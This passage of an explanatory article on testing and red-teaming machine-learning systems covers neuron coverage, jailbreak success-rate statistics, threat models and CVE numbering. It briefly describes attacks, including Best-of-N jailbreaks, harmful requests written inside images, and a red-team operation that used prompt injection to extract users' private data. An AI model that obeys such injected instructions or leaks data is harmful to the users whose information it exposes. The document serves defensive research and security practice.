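3. It runs the program on the changed input. If the program crashes, it saves the input for an engineer to examine.
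4. If the input made the program run code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes.
5. It goes back to step 2.

*Coverage* is the share of a program's code that a set of tests has run. To see why step 4 helps, suppose the program with the 0xdeadbeef bug checks its four input bytes one after another and runs new code after each correct byte. A fuzzer that changes one byte at a time will get the first byte right after about 1,000 tries on average, keep that input, and go on to the next byte. It reaches the bug after several thousand tries instead of several billion.

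Step 3 is easy because hardly any program is supposed to crash. The fuzzer doesn't need to know what the program is for.

A fuzzer tries to find inputs that run new code, and it detects failures by checking for crashes. Neither step works unchanged on a neural network. A network does the same multiplications and additions whatever picture it receives, and in most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran 100 percent of the code. After that, a fuzzer has no new code to find. A wrong answer doesn't crash the program either. Stevens and colleagues got around this by making OpenCV crash whenever it missed a face, but they had to start with a photograph that they knew contained one.

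### What replaces the code and the crash

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, counts neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron is a unit of the network that combines numbers from earlier units and outputs one number. It counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. For a set of test inputs T:

neuron coverage of T = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for some x in T) / (number of neurons in the network)

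Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold, t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which the same activity produces 67 percent coverage when t is 0 and 17 percent when t is 0.75.

DeepXplore treats disagreement between several models that do the same job as a sign of failure. If one self-driving model steers right and the others steer left, at least one of them is probably wrong. The tool uses gradients to alter a picture so that the models disagree and more neurons become active. In one case, a steering model correctly turned left on a picture of a road, but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. On average, DeepXplore found a wrong answer within a second on an ordinary laptop. It can't find mistakes that all the models make, which are probably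 common because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another.

Odena and Goodfellow thought neuron coverage was too easy to achieve. They cite a finding that 25 random pictures of digits covered nearly all the neurons of a digit-reading network. Their tool, TensorFuzz, records some neurons' outputs for each input and keeps the input if those outputs are far enough from all the earlier ones. The user defines what counts as a failure, such as a disagreement between a network and a compressed copy of it, or unwanted text from a small language model.

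One TensorFuzz experiment looked for "not a number", the value a computer returns for a calculation like zero divided by zero. It used a digit-reading network trained to 98 percent accuracy with a deliberately badly written loss function. No picture in the standard collection of digits caused a numerical error, but TensorFuzz quickly found altered pictures that did. This is close to fuzzing in the original sense, because "not a number" is as clearly wrong as a crash and an engineer can correct the arithmetic that produces it.

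Later tools for image networks, such as DeepHunter, which *RobOT* (2021) describes, used finer-grained versions of neuron coverage to guide the fuzzer.

Some attacks on language models keep only the random changes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) mentions a jailbreak called Best-of-N, which randomly changes a prompt before each attempt, much like a simple fuzzer without coverage. A *judge* checks each response to determine whether the attack succeeded, taking the place of the crash in fuzzing. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model.

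| Method | Signal of failure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Software fuzzer | The program crashes | Misses wrong answers that cause no crash |
| Steered fuzzing of OpenCV | An added crash when the program finds no face | The tester must know the right answer beforehand |
| DeepXplore | Similar models disagree | Misses mistakes that the models share |
| TensorFuzz | A condition that the user defines | Finds only failures the user thought of |
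| Adversarial attack on a classifier | The answer becomes wrong after a small change | The change must not alter what a person sees |
| Prompt attack on a language model | A judge calls the response a success | The judge can be wrong in either direction |

### Does higher neuron coverage make a better test?

Harel-Canada and colleagues checked whether test inputs that cover more neurons also find more faults. They modified two standard algorithms for making adversarial examples by adding a term that rewards spreading activity over more neurons. They varied the term's strength and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites, each based on 100 images, for eight networks. Six networks classified digits or small photographs, and two steered a car. A wrong answer on an altered image counted as a fault, so the attack's success rate served as the measure of faults.

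They then calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and faults for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Of the 64 correlations, only 2 were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the pictures look less natural and to push the networks' answers towards a few classes. In one test, they started with equal numbers of each digit and raised coverage by about 40 percent. The network then answered "8" for 45 percent of the pictures.

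Part of the reason may be that neuron coverage counts which neurons a test suite activates but ignores the combinations in which they activate. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture with both covers both neurons, so adding a picture of a vehicle without a stop sign doesn't increase their coverage. If each of n neurons can be on or off, there are 2ⁿ combinations, but a test suite can reach full coverage with only the one in which every neuron is on.

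The design probably makes coverage look somewhat worse than it is, because an attack that must also spread activity around is less able to cause errors. The attack's average success rate fell from 65 percent without the extra term to 35 percent with the strongest version. But Harel-Canada and colleagues also found no strong positive correlation between coverage and faults in test suites made by DeepXplore itself.

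They don't claim that neuron coverage is useless, and they point out that code coverage has a similar problem. A 2014 study of ordinary software found that code coverage did not correlate strongly with how well tests find faults. Coverage can still guide a fuzzer well in choosing which inputs to keep, even if it is a poor measure of how good the finished tests are. For neural networks, it is doubtful even as a guide. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to coverage more likely came from the accompanying search for adversarial inputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which repeated a 2020 study by Yan, Tao and colleagues, found that coverage-driven methods exposed fewer defects than plain gradient-based attacks.

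Some researchers have tried to repair the measure instead of abandoning it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposes a replacement called NLC, which measures how the outputs of a layer's neurons vary together across the tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC doesn't behave like coverage. In their example, a neuron outputs +10 on one test and −10 on another, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. Adding tests can't lower the number of lines covered in code coverage, because a line that an earlier test ran still counts as covered.

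NLC's inventors suggested ignoring any test that lowers the NLC value. The result then depends on the order of the tests, which alone could lower it by up to 10.42 percent in experiments by Kim and colleagues. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

The results for language models are also discouraging. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on five models from families such as BERT and GPT-2, which are small by current standards. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage only 0.32 percent more than inputs with random noise. Coverage therefore seems to rise because an input is new, whether or not the model gets it wrong. The measures were better indicators of variety, since more varied test suites scored higher in most of the 33 configurations.

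### Penetration tests and red teams

In a *penetration test*, hired experts try to break into an agreed set of systems and report the vulnerabilities they find. *Red teaming* has a military origin. In the 1960s, the US military used "red team" for people who played the Soviet Union against a "blue team" playing the United States. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) explain in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that a red team in computer security likewise starts from an adversary and works out what that adversary could do. For example, a red team might try to reach a company's payroll records by any permitted means, including a phone call to the help desk, while the company's security staff try to catch them.

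AI developers use "red teaming" more loosely. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including harmful or discriminatory outputs. Under that definition, a red team uses adversarial methods but doesn't have to imitate a particular adversary or face anyone defending the system. The table compares typical practice, though the boundaries are unclear even within security.

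| | Penetration test | Security red team | AI red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find vulnerabilities an attacker could use | See whether a given adversary could reach a target, and whether defenders would notice | Usually to find harmful outputs, sometimes also security flaws |
| Scope | An agreed list of systems | The organisation, including its staff if the rules allow | Often a single model, sometimes a whole product |
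| Access | Anything from a public website to the source code | Usually what the adversary would have | Usually prompts only, sometimes a model without its safeguards |
| Output | A list of vulnerabilities with evidence | An account of the route and of what the defenders missed | Examples, a dataset, a success rate, or nothing public |

In machine learning, "red teaming" covers very different activities. Feffer and colleagues compared six public cases, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and found no agreement on what to test, who should test it or what to publish. The testers included experts in fields such as national security, crowdworkers paid by the hour, and language models. Testers with little time sometimes focused on one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and left harder kinds untested. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples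 of harmful behaviour, including all 38,961 attacks from one exercise.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. They studied only what companies had disclosed by early 2024 and acknowledge that companies may do more in private.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. In one operation, the team used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. It then used prompt injection to make the product write a script that called those functions. The team ran the script and extracted users' private data. All of these steps, except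 perhaps the first, would be familiar to a penetration tester.

Another operation tested a model that accepts pictures and text. The model usually refused dangerous requests when they were typed but often complied when the team wrote them on a picture. The team didn't break into any system. Bullwinkel and colleagues record the weakness as insufficient safety training, which doesn't identify a component that an engineer could inspect.

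Microsoft's team also simulates ordinary users who come across harmful output by accident, so some of its red teaming involves no adversary. Bullwinkel and colleagues still distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark measures kinds of harm already defined, whereas a red team can look for new ones, such as a model persuading people to fall for scams over the phone.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that there is a "critical disconnect" between established security practice and AI red teaming, which it considers too narrowly focused on flaws in models. Microsoft's attacks on whole products are an exception, but its picture test has this narrow focus.

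### One success in how many attempts?

A security researcher who reports a vulnerability often includes a *proof of concept*, an exploit that demonstrates the flaw, usually harmlessly, for example by opening the calculator on the target machine. AI red teams often report an *attack success rate* instead. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that this is normally the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. If the goal is to get instructions for building a phishing website, for example, researchers may make hundreds of attempts and count the goal as achieved if one succeeds.

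The number of attempts matters because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Suppose a prompt gets a forbidden answer in 2 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

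Two research teams could correctly report different success rates, one 2 percent and the other 87 percent, for the same prompt and model.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison. A new jailbreak method had a success rate of 89 percent and an older one 31 percent, but the new method could choose from 392 responses to each request and the older one had only one. A method with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the randomness turned up, and got at least one "successful" response for 83 percent of the requests.

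That figure doesn't show that the model was dangerous, because many of the 160 requests, taken from another study, weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

An average success rate can also hide how the successes are spread. For example, two models might each give a forbidden answer in 2 percent of attempts, averaged over 100 different requests. The first has a 2 percent chance of failing on each attempt at any request, while the second always fails on two of the requests and never on the other 98. After 100 attempts at each request, an attacker can expect to have succeeded on about 87 requests with the first model but only two with the second. Which model is safer depends on whether the attacker wants one of the two answers the second model always gives.

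The judge adds errors of its own. If a is the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the judge recognises and F the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

T · a + F · (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate of 50 percent and the judge correctly classifies 80 percent of the responses from each. The measured rates differ, at 60 and 46 percent, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. Repeated attempts also make a false alarm on any given request more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, independently each time, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on 98 percent of requests after 392 attempts at each.

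A proof of concept depends less on a judge when the attack has an effect outside the conversation. In Microsoft's operation against the product with internal functions, the team either had users' private data or didn't. When a chatbot gives an answer that seems forbidden, someone still has to decide whether it breaks the rule, but a reader can judge one example more easily than thousands. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore exempt red teaming from much of their criticism when it serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a behaviour can occur but doesn't estimate how often.

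A prompt that works 2 percent of the time can be a valid proof of concept. Some software exploits also need many tries because they depend on timing, and security researchers still count them as working if the attacker can easily try again. But someone who tries the prompt ten times has an 82 percent chance of seeing no success, and needs 149 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Anyone who reports such a prompt should therefore state the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and how many succeeded.

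## Where do security practitioners and machine-learning researchers misunderstand each other?

Anyone who reports a working attack should also say what capabilities the attacker had, because a prompt that works only for someone who can rewrite a product's instructions poses little threat. Both fields use the term *threat model* for an account of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, but they arrive at that account in different ways.

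### Assumed attackers and observed attackers

According to Spring and colleagues, machine-learning researchers write a threat model by declaring what the attacker can do, usually in mathematical form, and then study what follows, much as cryptographers do. In operational security, the daily defence of real systems, practitioners develop a threat model by investigating what adversaries can do or have done. Spring and colleagues call the difference subtle and say that it may cause miscommunication, though they don't document a case.

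Machine-learning researchers and security practitioners can mean different things by "threat model". Suppose a company that checks photographs of identity cards asks one of each for a threat model. The researcher writes that the attacker knows the model's parameters and can change every pixel by up to 0.02. The practitioner talks to the fraud team and writes that two gangs are submitting edited cards and that nobody seems to have tried to copy the model. The researcher has specified what the model should withstand, while the practitioner has described the threats the company faces. Because both documents are called threat models, a manager who asked for one might not notice that they had received the other.

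A declared threat model may describe an attacker who doesn't exist, while one based on observed attacks leaves out those that nobody has tried or noticed. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) quotes a developer whose product let people upload pictures. Because the company had not seen much abuse of this feature, the developer concluded that poisoning was "not really a concern". But a well-made backdoor hardly affects a model's accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the company might not have noticed one.

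### How to measure a small change

The most popular threat models for adversarial examples limit the size of the change to the input, which requires a way to measure size. Call the change to the first pixel δ₁, the change to the second δ₂, and so on up to δₙ. For p of 1 or more, the *L_p norm* of the whole change is

(|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The Lp norm with p = 1 is the total size of all the changes, and with p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest change has more influence on the result, so L∞ is defined as just the largest change. Researchers also use "L0" for the number of pixels changed, although it isn't strictly a norm.

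The cat-and-dog program described earlier has 1,000 features, and the attack on it changed each by 0.02. The table compares that attack with turning a single black pixel white, with each feature standing for a pixel.

| Measure | 1,000 pixels changed by 0.02 each | One pixel changed from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ (largest change) | 0.02 | 1 |
| L2 (distance) | about 0.63 | 1 |
| L1 (total change) | 20 | 1 |
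| L0 (pixels changed) | 1,000 | 1 |

A limit of 0.02 on the L∞ norm permits an attack that changes every pixel slightly and forbids one that turns a single black pixel white, though few people would notice one white dot. A limit of 1 on the L1 norm does the reverse. The choice of norm therefore determines what kind of attacker the researchers are studying. A NIST draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls an evasion attack "dense" if it makes small changes to many features and "sparse" if it changes as few as it can.

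These limits are convenient because they allow exact answers. If no feature of the cat photograph may change by more than ε, the same multiplication as before shows that its score of +1.5 can't fall by more than 100ε, so the photograph keeps the label "cat" for every ε below 0.015. This calculation covers every alteration within the limit, which no amount of testing could do. With an L2 limit of ε, the score can fall by at most about 3.16ε, so the label can't change if ε is below about 0.47.

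The worst case is much harder to calculate for a large neural network, but it still has a definite value, and research teams that use the same limit can compare their results. Spring and colleagues criticise these threat models but grant that they are easy to analyse and have helped researchers develop a principled understanding of how learning systems behave.

### An attacker who can change the whole file

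Computer permissions are often all or nothing, so someone who can write to a file can usually write anything to it. For this reason, Spring and colleagues find it "somewhat implausible" that an attacker who supplies the picture would change each pixel only slightly.

For example, a website might use a model to block a banned photograph. A user who wants to get it past the model needs other people to recognise it, but he can still mirror it, crop it or put a thick frame around it. Even a change that nobody can see may be very large in an L_p norm. If a picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. No change could be larger in any L_p norm, but the picture looks the same. The draft by Tabassi and colleagues uses the term "perceptual distance" for a measure meant to follow human judgement,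 but such measures are harder to use in exact mathematics.

A small limit on how much an attacker can change an input can be realistic when something in the real setting enforces it. Spring and colleagues mention human guards, who might stop a person holding a strange picture up to a camera but miss a faint pattern.

A bounded threat model is more useful for showing that a model is weak than for showing that it is safe. If an attack succeeds with changes of at most 0.02, an attacker with the same knowledge who can change the file freely can also succeed, by making the same small change. But a defence that withstands every change of up to 0.02 may still fail on a cropped picture. Cryptographers usually avoid this problem by assuming an attacker stronger than any they expect, so that a proof also covers weaker ones. Papers on adversarial examples often do this for the attacker's knowledge by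 assuming access to all the parameters, but an L_p limit makes the attacker weaker than many real ones.

Machine-learning researchers have raised similar objections. Bieringer and colleagues list a 2018 paper by Gilmer and others among those that criticise the field's threat models as having little practical relevance. Goodfellow, who introduced the gradient-sign attack, co-wrote that paper. In 2020, Spring and colleagues described the people who studied stickers on signs, poisoned data and backdoors in published models as a minority in the field. The prompt injection tests described earlier, in which attackers could write whatever they liked, are closer to the operational kind of threat model.

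### Sentences with two readings

The two meanings of "threat model" are so close that people may not notice the difference. Other shared words differ more in meaning. Each sentence below is normal in at least one of the fields.

| Sentence | In security | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| "We used adversarial training." | They trained staff or software to deal with attackers | They added adversarial examples to the training data or, in looser use, trained two networks against each other |
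| "The agent exploits too early." | A program attacks a system before it should | A program settles for the best action it knows instead of exploring others |
| "It found an exploit in the game." | It found a way to break the game's security | It found a way to score points without doing the intended task |
| "The policy was wrong." | The rule about what the system must never allow was wrong | The learned rule by which a program chooses its actions was wrong |
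| "We stopped the injection attack." | They stopped outside text from acting as a command | They kept an attacker's examples out of the training data |
| "This is an exploratory attack." | The attacker is only looking around | The attacker leaves the training data alone, but may well be causing wrong answers |
| "Assume a zero-knowledge attacker." | Something to do with zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that a statement is true | An attacker who knows nothing about the inside of the model |

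The second reading of the first sentence comes from *generative adversarial networks*. One network makes artificial data, such as pictures of faces, while an "adversary" network is trained to tell that data from real data, and the competition improves the first network's output. This work need not involve an attacker, but according to Spring and colleagues, some communities call it "adversarial machine learning".

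The draft by Tabassi and colleagues uses "policy", "injection", "exploratory attack" and "zero-knowledge attack" in their machine-learning senses. Its entry for "input manipulation attack" begins by calling the attack "a threat model", but a security analyst would distinguish an attack from a threat model.

Spring and colleagues find that "white box" and "black box" mean much the same in attacks on models as in fuzzing. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's internals, and a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Spring and colleagues prefer "full-access" and "query-access", which are clearer. Practitioners and researchers can still misunderstand each other about what the output contains. Tabassi and colleagues note that attacks without gradients typically need the model's confidence values to work well. If a bank's website shows customers only "approved" or "declined",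 a published black-box attack may fail there, even though the bank's penetration testers would also describe their access as black box.

Most of these overlaps in terminology probably cause only brief confusion. A security practitioner who hears that an agent "exploits too early", for example, is unlikely to mistake this for an attack. A word causes more trouble when more than one meaning is plausible in the same conversation. If a supplier says that its product is protected against injection, the customer might think of SQL, prompts or training data, and protection against one of these does nothing about the others.

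### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

"AI vulnerability" is ambiguous. It can mean a flaw in an AI system, such as a chatbot leaking private data, or a flaw that an AI system found, perhaps in a printer driver. On 30 July 2026, the CVE Program held an online forum called "AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery". More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. The CVE Program's (2026) notes from the forum deal almost entirely with the second meaning.

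Participants described report volumes at least ten times higher than before, along with duplicate reports, invented evidence and well-written accounts of flaws that didn't exist. They worried about overworked volunteers who maintain free software. These problems can arise even when the software being reported on doesn't contain a model.

A short list in the notes, headed "New AI-specific risks", partly concerns the first meaning. It includes prompt attacks, data leaks and immature AI libraries. Its last item, "Increased AI-related findings and disclosures", could have either meaning. The notes don't mention the ambiguity, and it probably didn't confuse participants at a forum with that title, but a manager who later reads that "AI vulnerabilities" have increased tenfold might be confused. Many more reports about ordinary software call for more people and tools to check the reports and fix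 the flaws, whereas flaws in a company's own chatbot may call for a different design.

The two meanings can also apply to the same case. Erick Galinkin of Nvidia told the forum that models used to sort incoming reports can be manipulated. If planted text manipulated such a model, as in Thacker's example of the security logs, the model would be a tool for handling vulnerabilities and would also have one itself.

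Respondents also complained of reports that ignored a product's "trust or threat models". A threat model here is the supplier's statement of which attackers the product is meant to withstand. For example, a report may prove that an administrator can delete every file on a server, when the supplier intended administrators to be able to do so. Similar disagreements about policy make it hard to say when a machine-learning model's wrong answer is a vulnerability.

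### What fifteen practitioners said

Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 people who build machine-learning products to find out how they think about attacks. All 15 worked at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Two multinationals had refused to take part after assessing the risks. Of the 14 participants who filled in a questionnaire, 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning, and about half had a similar background in security.

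The interviews lasted 40 minutes on average. Participants described one of their projects, drew its steps on a digital whiteboard and said where attacks might happen. The interviewers then showed them examples of attacks and asked how these might work in their own project. Two researchers independently labelled the topics in the transcripts and drawings. Their agreement was 0.71 for the transcripts and 0.85 for the drawings, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

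Interview participants often did not clearly separate attacks on models from ordinary security. One began by discussing evasion and ended up discussing the keys that control access to the system. Another thought that membership inference would require someone to log in to the company's computers, although an attacker can do it by sending ordinary queries. A participant asked about poisoning and backdoors thought of a malicious Python module, but the interviewers meant a model's learned response to a trigger.

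Participants did, however, distinguish attacks on models from ordinary security threats. Model stealing and breaches of a company's code have a similar result, and their labels usually appeared together. But 11 participants mentioned data breaches and only three mentioned membership inference, and those two labels appeared together only twice. Participants also took ordinary threats more seriously. Seven of the 15 doubted that anyone would have the motive or ability to attack their model, and four said that such attacks were the responsibility of someone else, such as a client or another team.

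Thirteen participants mentioned ordinary defences such as passwords and encryption. Eight mentioned a measure that makes a model harder to attack, but their companies had often adopted it for another reason. Some had a person check the model's results, for instance, without thinking of this as a defence.

Some answers that look confused may have been sensible. Malicious code in a Python module is a real backdoor, and the interviewers had asked about "backdoors" without saying which of the word's two meanings they intended. Another participant said that a poisoner would first have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure. Bieringer and colleagues count this as mixing the two subjects, because a poisoner can act through data that users upload. But if this company trained only on data that outsiders couldn't add to, breaking into the cloud might have been the attacker's only way in. Someone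 with an operational threat model would ask about access first.

Participants also talked about larger systems than researchers usually study. Six of the 15 described several uses of machine learning in one project, or several separate chains of processing steps. One said the project's models were chained, each feeding the next. A researcher who shows that one of those models is easy to fool has found a weakness, but an earlier step may alter or block the attacker's input, and a later step may catch the model's wrong answer.

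The study supports the modest claim that knowledge is uneven and that a term can make people think of the wrong attack. Formal knowledge didn't guarantee a good answer, and one participant who claimed no knowledge of security or of attacks on models correctly explained how to steal a model by sending it 100,000 images and collecting the results.

The study did not measure whether this confusion caused harm, such as making the participants' products easier to attack. Nor did it compare those products with ones whose developers used the terms correctly. Its reports of real attacks came from a participant who worked in cybersecurity and had seen criminals use gaps in AI systems to commit partly automated fraud. The participant thought these criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that fifteen people at small firms can't represent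 the whole industry. They presented their results in August 2022, a month before prompt injection was named, so the interviews are limited evidence of how people understand attacks on today's language models.

Bieringer and colleagues report that interviews by Kumar and others (2020) also found practitioners poorly prepared to secure machine-learning systems. In those interviews and in a study by Mirsky and others, practitioners worried most about poisoning and model theft, while most academic work was about evasion. This is a difference in priorities, which shared definitions would not remove. A survey by Boenisch and others scored people's awareness, but the score combines attacks on models with privacy and ordinary security, so it doesn't measure whether people confuse these topics.

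### Attempts at a common vocabulary

Microsoft and Harvard led an early attempt to give programmers, people who respond to security incidents, lawyers and policymakers a common language. According to Spring and colleagues, its list contains 11 ways in which someone can deliberately make a machine-learning system fail:

- changing inputs slightly
- poisoning the training data
- reconstructing private training data from a model
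- membership inference
- stealing a model
- reprogramming a system to do a different task
- using adversarial examples in the physical world
- recovering a customer's training data as a dishonest provider
- attacking the supply chain
- planting a backdoor in a model
- exploiting flaws in the software a system depends on

The list covers more than most academic surveys of the time because it includes suppliers and ordinary software. Spring and colleagues also approve of how it treats confidentiality, integrity and availability as assurances that a system should provide. But the entries overlap. A sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign could fall under the first or the seventh entry, and a poisoned model downloaded from the internet could fall under at least three. The overlap does little harm in a checklist, but it would make incidents hard to count.

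NIST's October 2019 draft, by Tabassi and colleagues, took most of its terms from academic surveys of attacks on models. Its glossary has 104 entries, including "attack" and "threat model" but not "vulnerability", "exploit" or "security policy". Elsewhere in the draft, vulnerabilities "are defined by the types of defenses, or lack thereof". That wording makes it hard to distinguish a flaw from a missing mitigation. SQL Server's missing length check and an office's failure to block port 1434 would be the same sort of vulnerability.

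The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the part of Carnegie Mellon University that includes CERT/CC, objected to definitions in NIST's draft report, NIST IR 8269. SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269* argues that adversarial machine learning uses security words very differently from other security communities, and that the draft's definitions conflict with ones NIST had already accepted. It asks NIST to map one set of definitions to the other explicitly. For instance, the draft defines an attack as an action meant to make a learning system malfunction. SEI recommends adding a standard internet definition, in which an attack is an intentional attempt to violate a system's security policy. It prefers the term "tactics, techniques, and procedures" for what the draft calls an attack.

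The charge shouldn't be put more strongly than that. The draft took its definitions of robustness, resilience and risk from NIST's security publications, so it did not ignore security vocabulary. Spring and colleagues' support for SEI is not independent either, because Galyardt and VanHoudnos worked on both documents.

SEI's best argument uses the example of a model that counts the people in a video frame. In one building, the model helps guard a door that people open with a badge and a PIN. In a chain of pharmacies, it counts customers in the queue so that managers can plan staffing. If the model fails to see people in winter hats, someone in a hat could slip through the door behind a colleague, which violates the building's security policy. The pharmacy's policy is to keep the count from unauthorised readers and the customers' identities from everyone, so missing people in hats makes the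 count less accurate but doesn't violate the policy.

SEI adds that a wrong count in the pharmacy is not a security violation even if somebody designs a special hat to fool the model. Under the draft's definition, wearing the hat would be an attack in both places, because it is an action meant to make the model malfunction. SEI's approach is more useful to a security team because it shows which of the two owners has to act.

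The pharmacy result depends on reading the policy narrowly, though. CERT/CC's definition allows implicit policies, and the chain presumably doesn't want a competitor to control its staffing plans by sending people wearing special hats. If so, using the hat violates an unwritten policy. SEI is right that the policy decides the matter, but its example shows how easily people can disagree about what the policy is.

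SEI also objected to the draft's scope. Many of the definitions apply only to models that sort inputs into classes, although other kinds of model can be attacked. The draft also left out the benchmark data that owners use to check a model already in service. An attacker who tampers with this data can make a good model look bad, so that the owner wastes money on retraining. The attacker can also make a failing model look sound, an attack for which the draft had no name.

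NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 in favour of a new document. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), addresses much of the objection about scope. It covers generative as well as predictive models, supply-chain attacks, and surrounding software such as tools that let a model act on private data. It is written for people who design, deploy and govern AI systems, while the draft was mainly for machine-learning researchers and practitioners.

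The answer is less clear on vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues describe their terminology as "consistent with the literature on AML" (adversarial machine learning), and that literature was the source of the terms SEI objected to. Individual definitions may still match NIST's security glossary, but consistency with the AML literature is a different aim from the mapping SEI asked for. In at least one case, the 2025 edition has moved away from ordinary security usage. The 2019 draft classified model theft as a breach of confidentiality and kept "privacy" for personal information. The 2025 edition lists model extraction as a privacy attack, even though a stolen model may reveal nothing about any person.

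The new edition also uses "ML model" and "algorithm" interchangeably, although a training algorithm and the model it produces are different things. Readers can usually tell which one is meant, but someone recording a flaw has to say whether it affects one company's model or every model trained the same way.

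## Can a learning algorithm or a trained model be given a vulnerability number?

A CVE number identifies a flaw in a product, so anyone who wants to number a flaw in machine learning has to say what the product is. The product could be the procedure that trains models, a single trained model, or the application around it. In 2020, Spring and colleagues used thought experiments to explore the first two options, imagining that each flaw had a number and asking what a security team would do with it.

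### One number for gradient descent

The first thought experiment starts from a real vulnerability note, VU#425163, which CERT/CC published under its own numbering system. It warns that attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent give almost any wrong answer. Gradient descent is the gradual adjustment of parameters described in the first section, and developers train nearly all neural networks with some form of it. The note has no CVE number, although CERT/CC is authorised to assign them. Three of the four people who wrote the paper had also written the note, so they were partly asking whether they should have given their own finding a CVE number.

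They applied the rules then in force, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020), one at a time. The table lists the rules that mattered most.

| Rule in 2020 | Applied to VU#425163 |
|---|---|
| If the product's owner considers an issue a vulnerability, it must count as one | Gradient descent has no owner to ask |
| If the issue violates the product's security policy, it should count | It counts if the policy is an acceptable error rate and an attacker can push the system past it |
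| If the issue has a negative impact, it may count | Some products that use gradient descent will probably suffer harm to their security, though others won't |
| If a specification can't be used securely, one number covers every product that uses it | Nobody knew a secure way to train a classifier by gradient descent |
| The issue must be public, and the product must be licensed or publicly available | Both the note and the algorithm are public |

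CVE numbers have been assigned to algorithms before, including MD5, the broken fingerprinting procedure from the first section. MD5 is an internet standard, so the standards body could act as its supplier. Gradient descent has no such owner. It has many variants, and the basic version for neural networks dates from the late 1980s. The researchers who published that version are the closest thing to a supplier, but nobody expects them to maintain it. Spring and colleagues didn't think the lack of an owner ruled out a CVE number, since people also find vulnerabilities in software that its makers have abandoned.

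The rule about specifications determines how many numbers to assign. Computers store most fractions inexactly, for example, and careless handling of the rounding errors has caused vulnerabilities such as CVE-2006-6499. Careful programmers can avoid this problem, so each program that gets it wrong should have its own number. If there is no way to do something without being vulnerable, the rules require a single number for all affected products, as can happen with a flaw in the design of a communications protocol. Spring and colleagues put gradient descent in the second group.

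The final rule required numbering authorities to consider only the written rules. On that basis, Spring and colleagues concluded that VU#425163 "deserves a CVE ID".

The 2020 rules permitted a vulnerability number for gradient descent, but it is doubtful that they called for one. Under the rule about security policies, the note "should" count only if an error rate is treated as the policy. But an attacker can succeed every time without noticeably changing the overall error rate, as in the spam filter example. Without that argument, the case rests on the rule about negative impact, under which an issue "may" count.

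### Why several analysts called it a weakness

When the team discussed the note with other analysts at CERT/CC, several people, including some team members, preferred to treat the issue as a weakness. One recurring concern was that nobody owns the algorithm. Another was that a model trained by gradient descent may be used in a product where no attacker can choose its input, in which case the product's owner can learn very little about the risk from the training method.

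The most practical objection was that many organisations have a policy of promptly fixing every numbered vulnerability, and they would break it by owning almost any neural network. This was because the only known remedy for VU#425163 was defence in depth, which means putting several layers of protection around the model.

A number might also have no effect. Scanners would rarely find the affected systems, because few products reveal which algorithm trained their models, and suppliers might call that information a trade secret. Somebody would have to record the algorithms by hand. Spring and colleagues accept that otherwise nobody would ever connect the number to a system in use.

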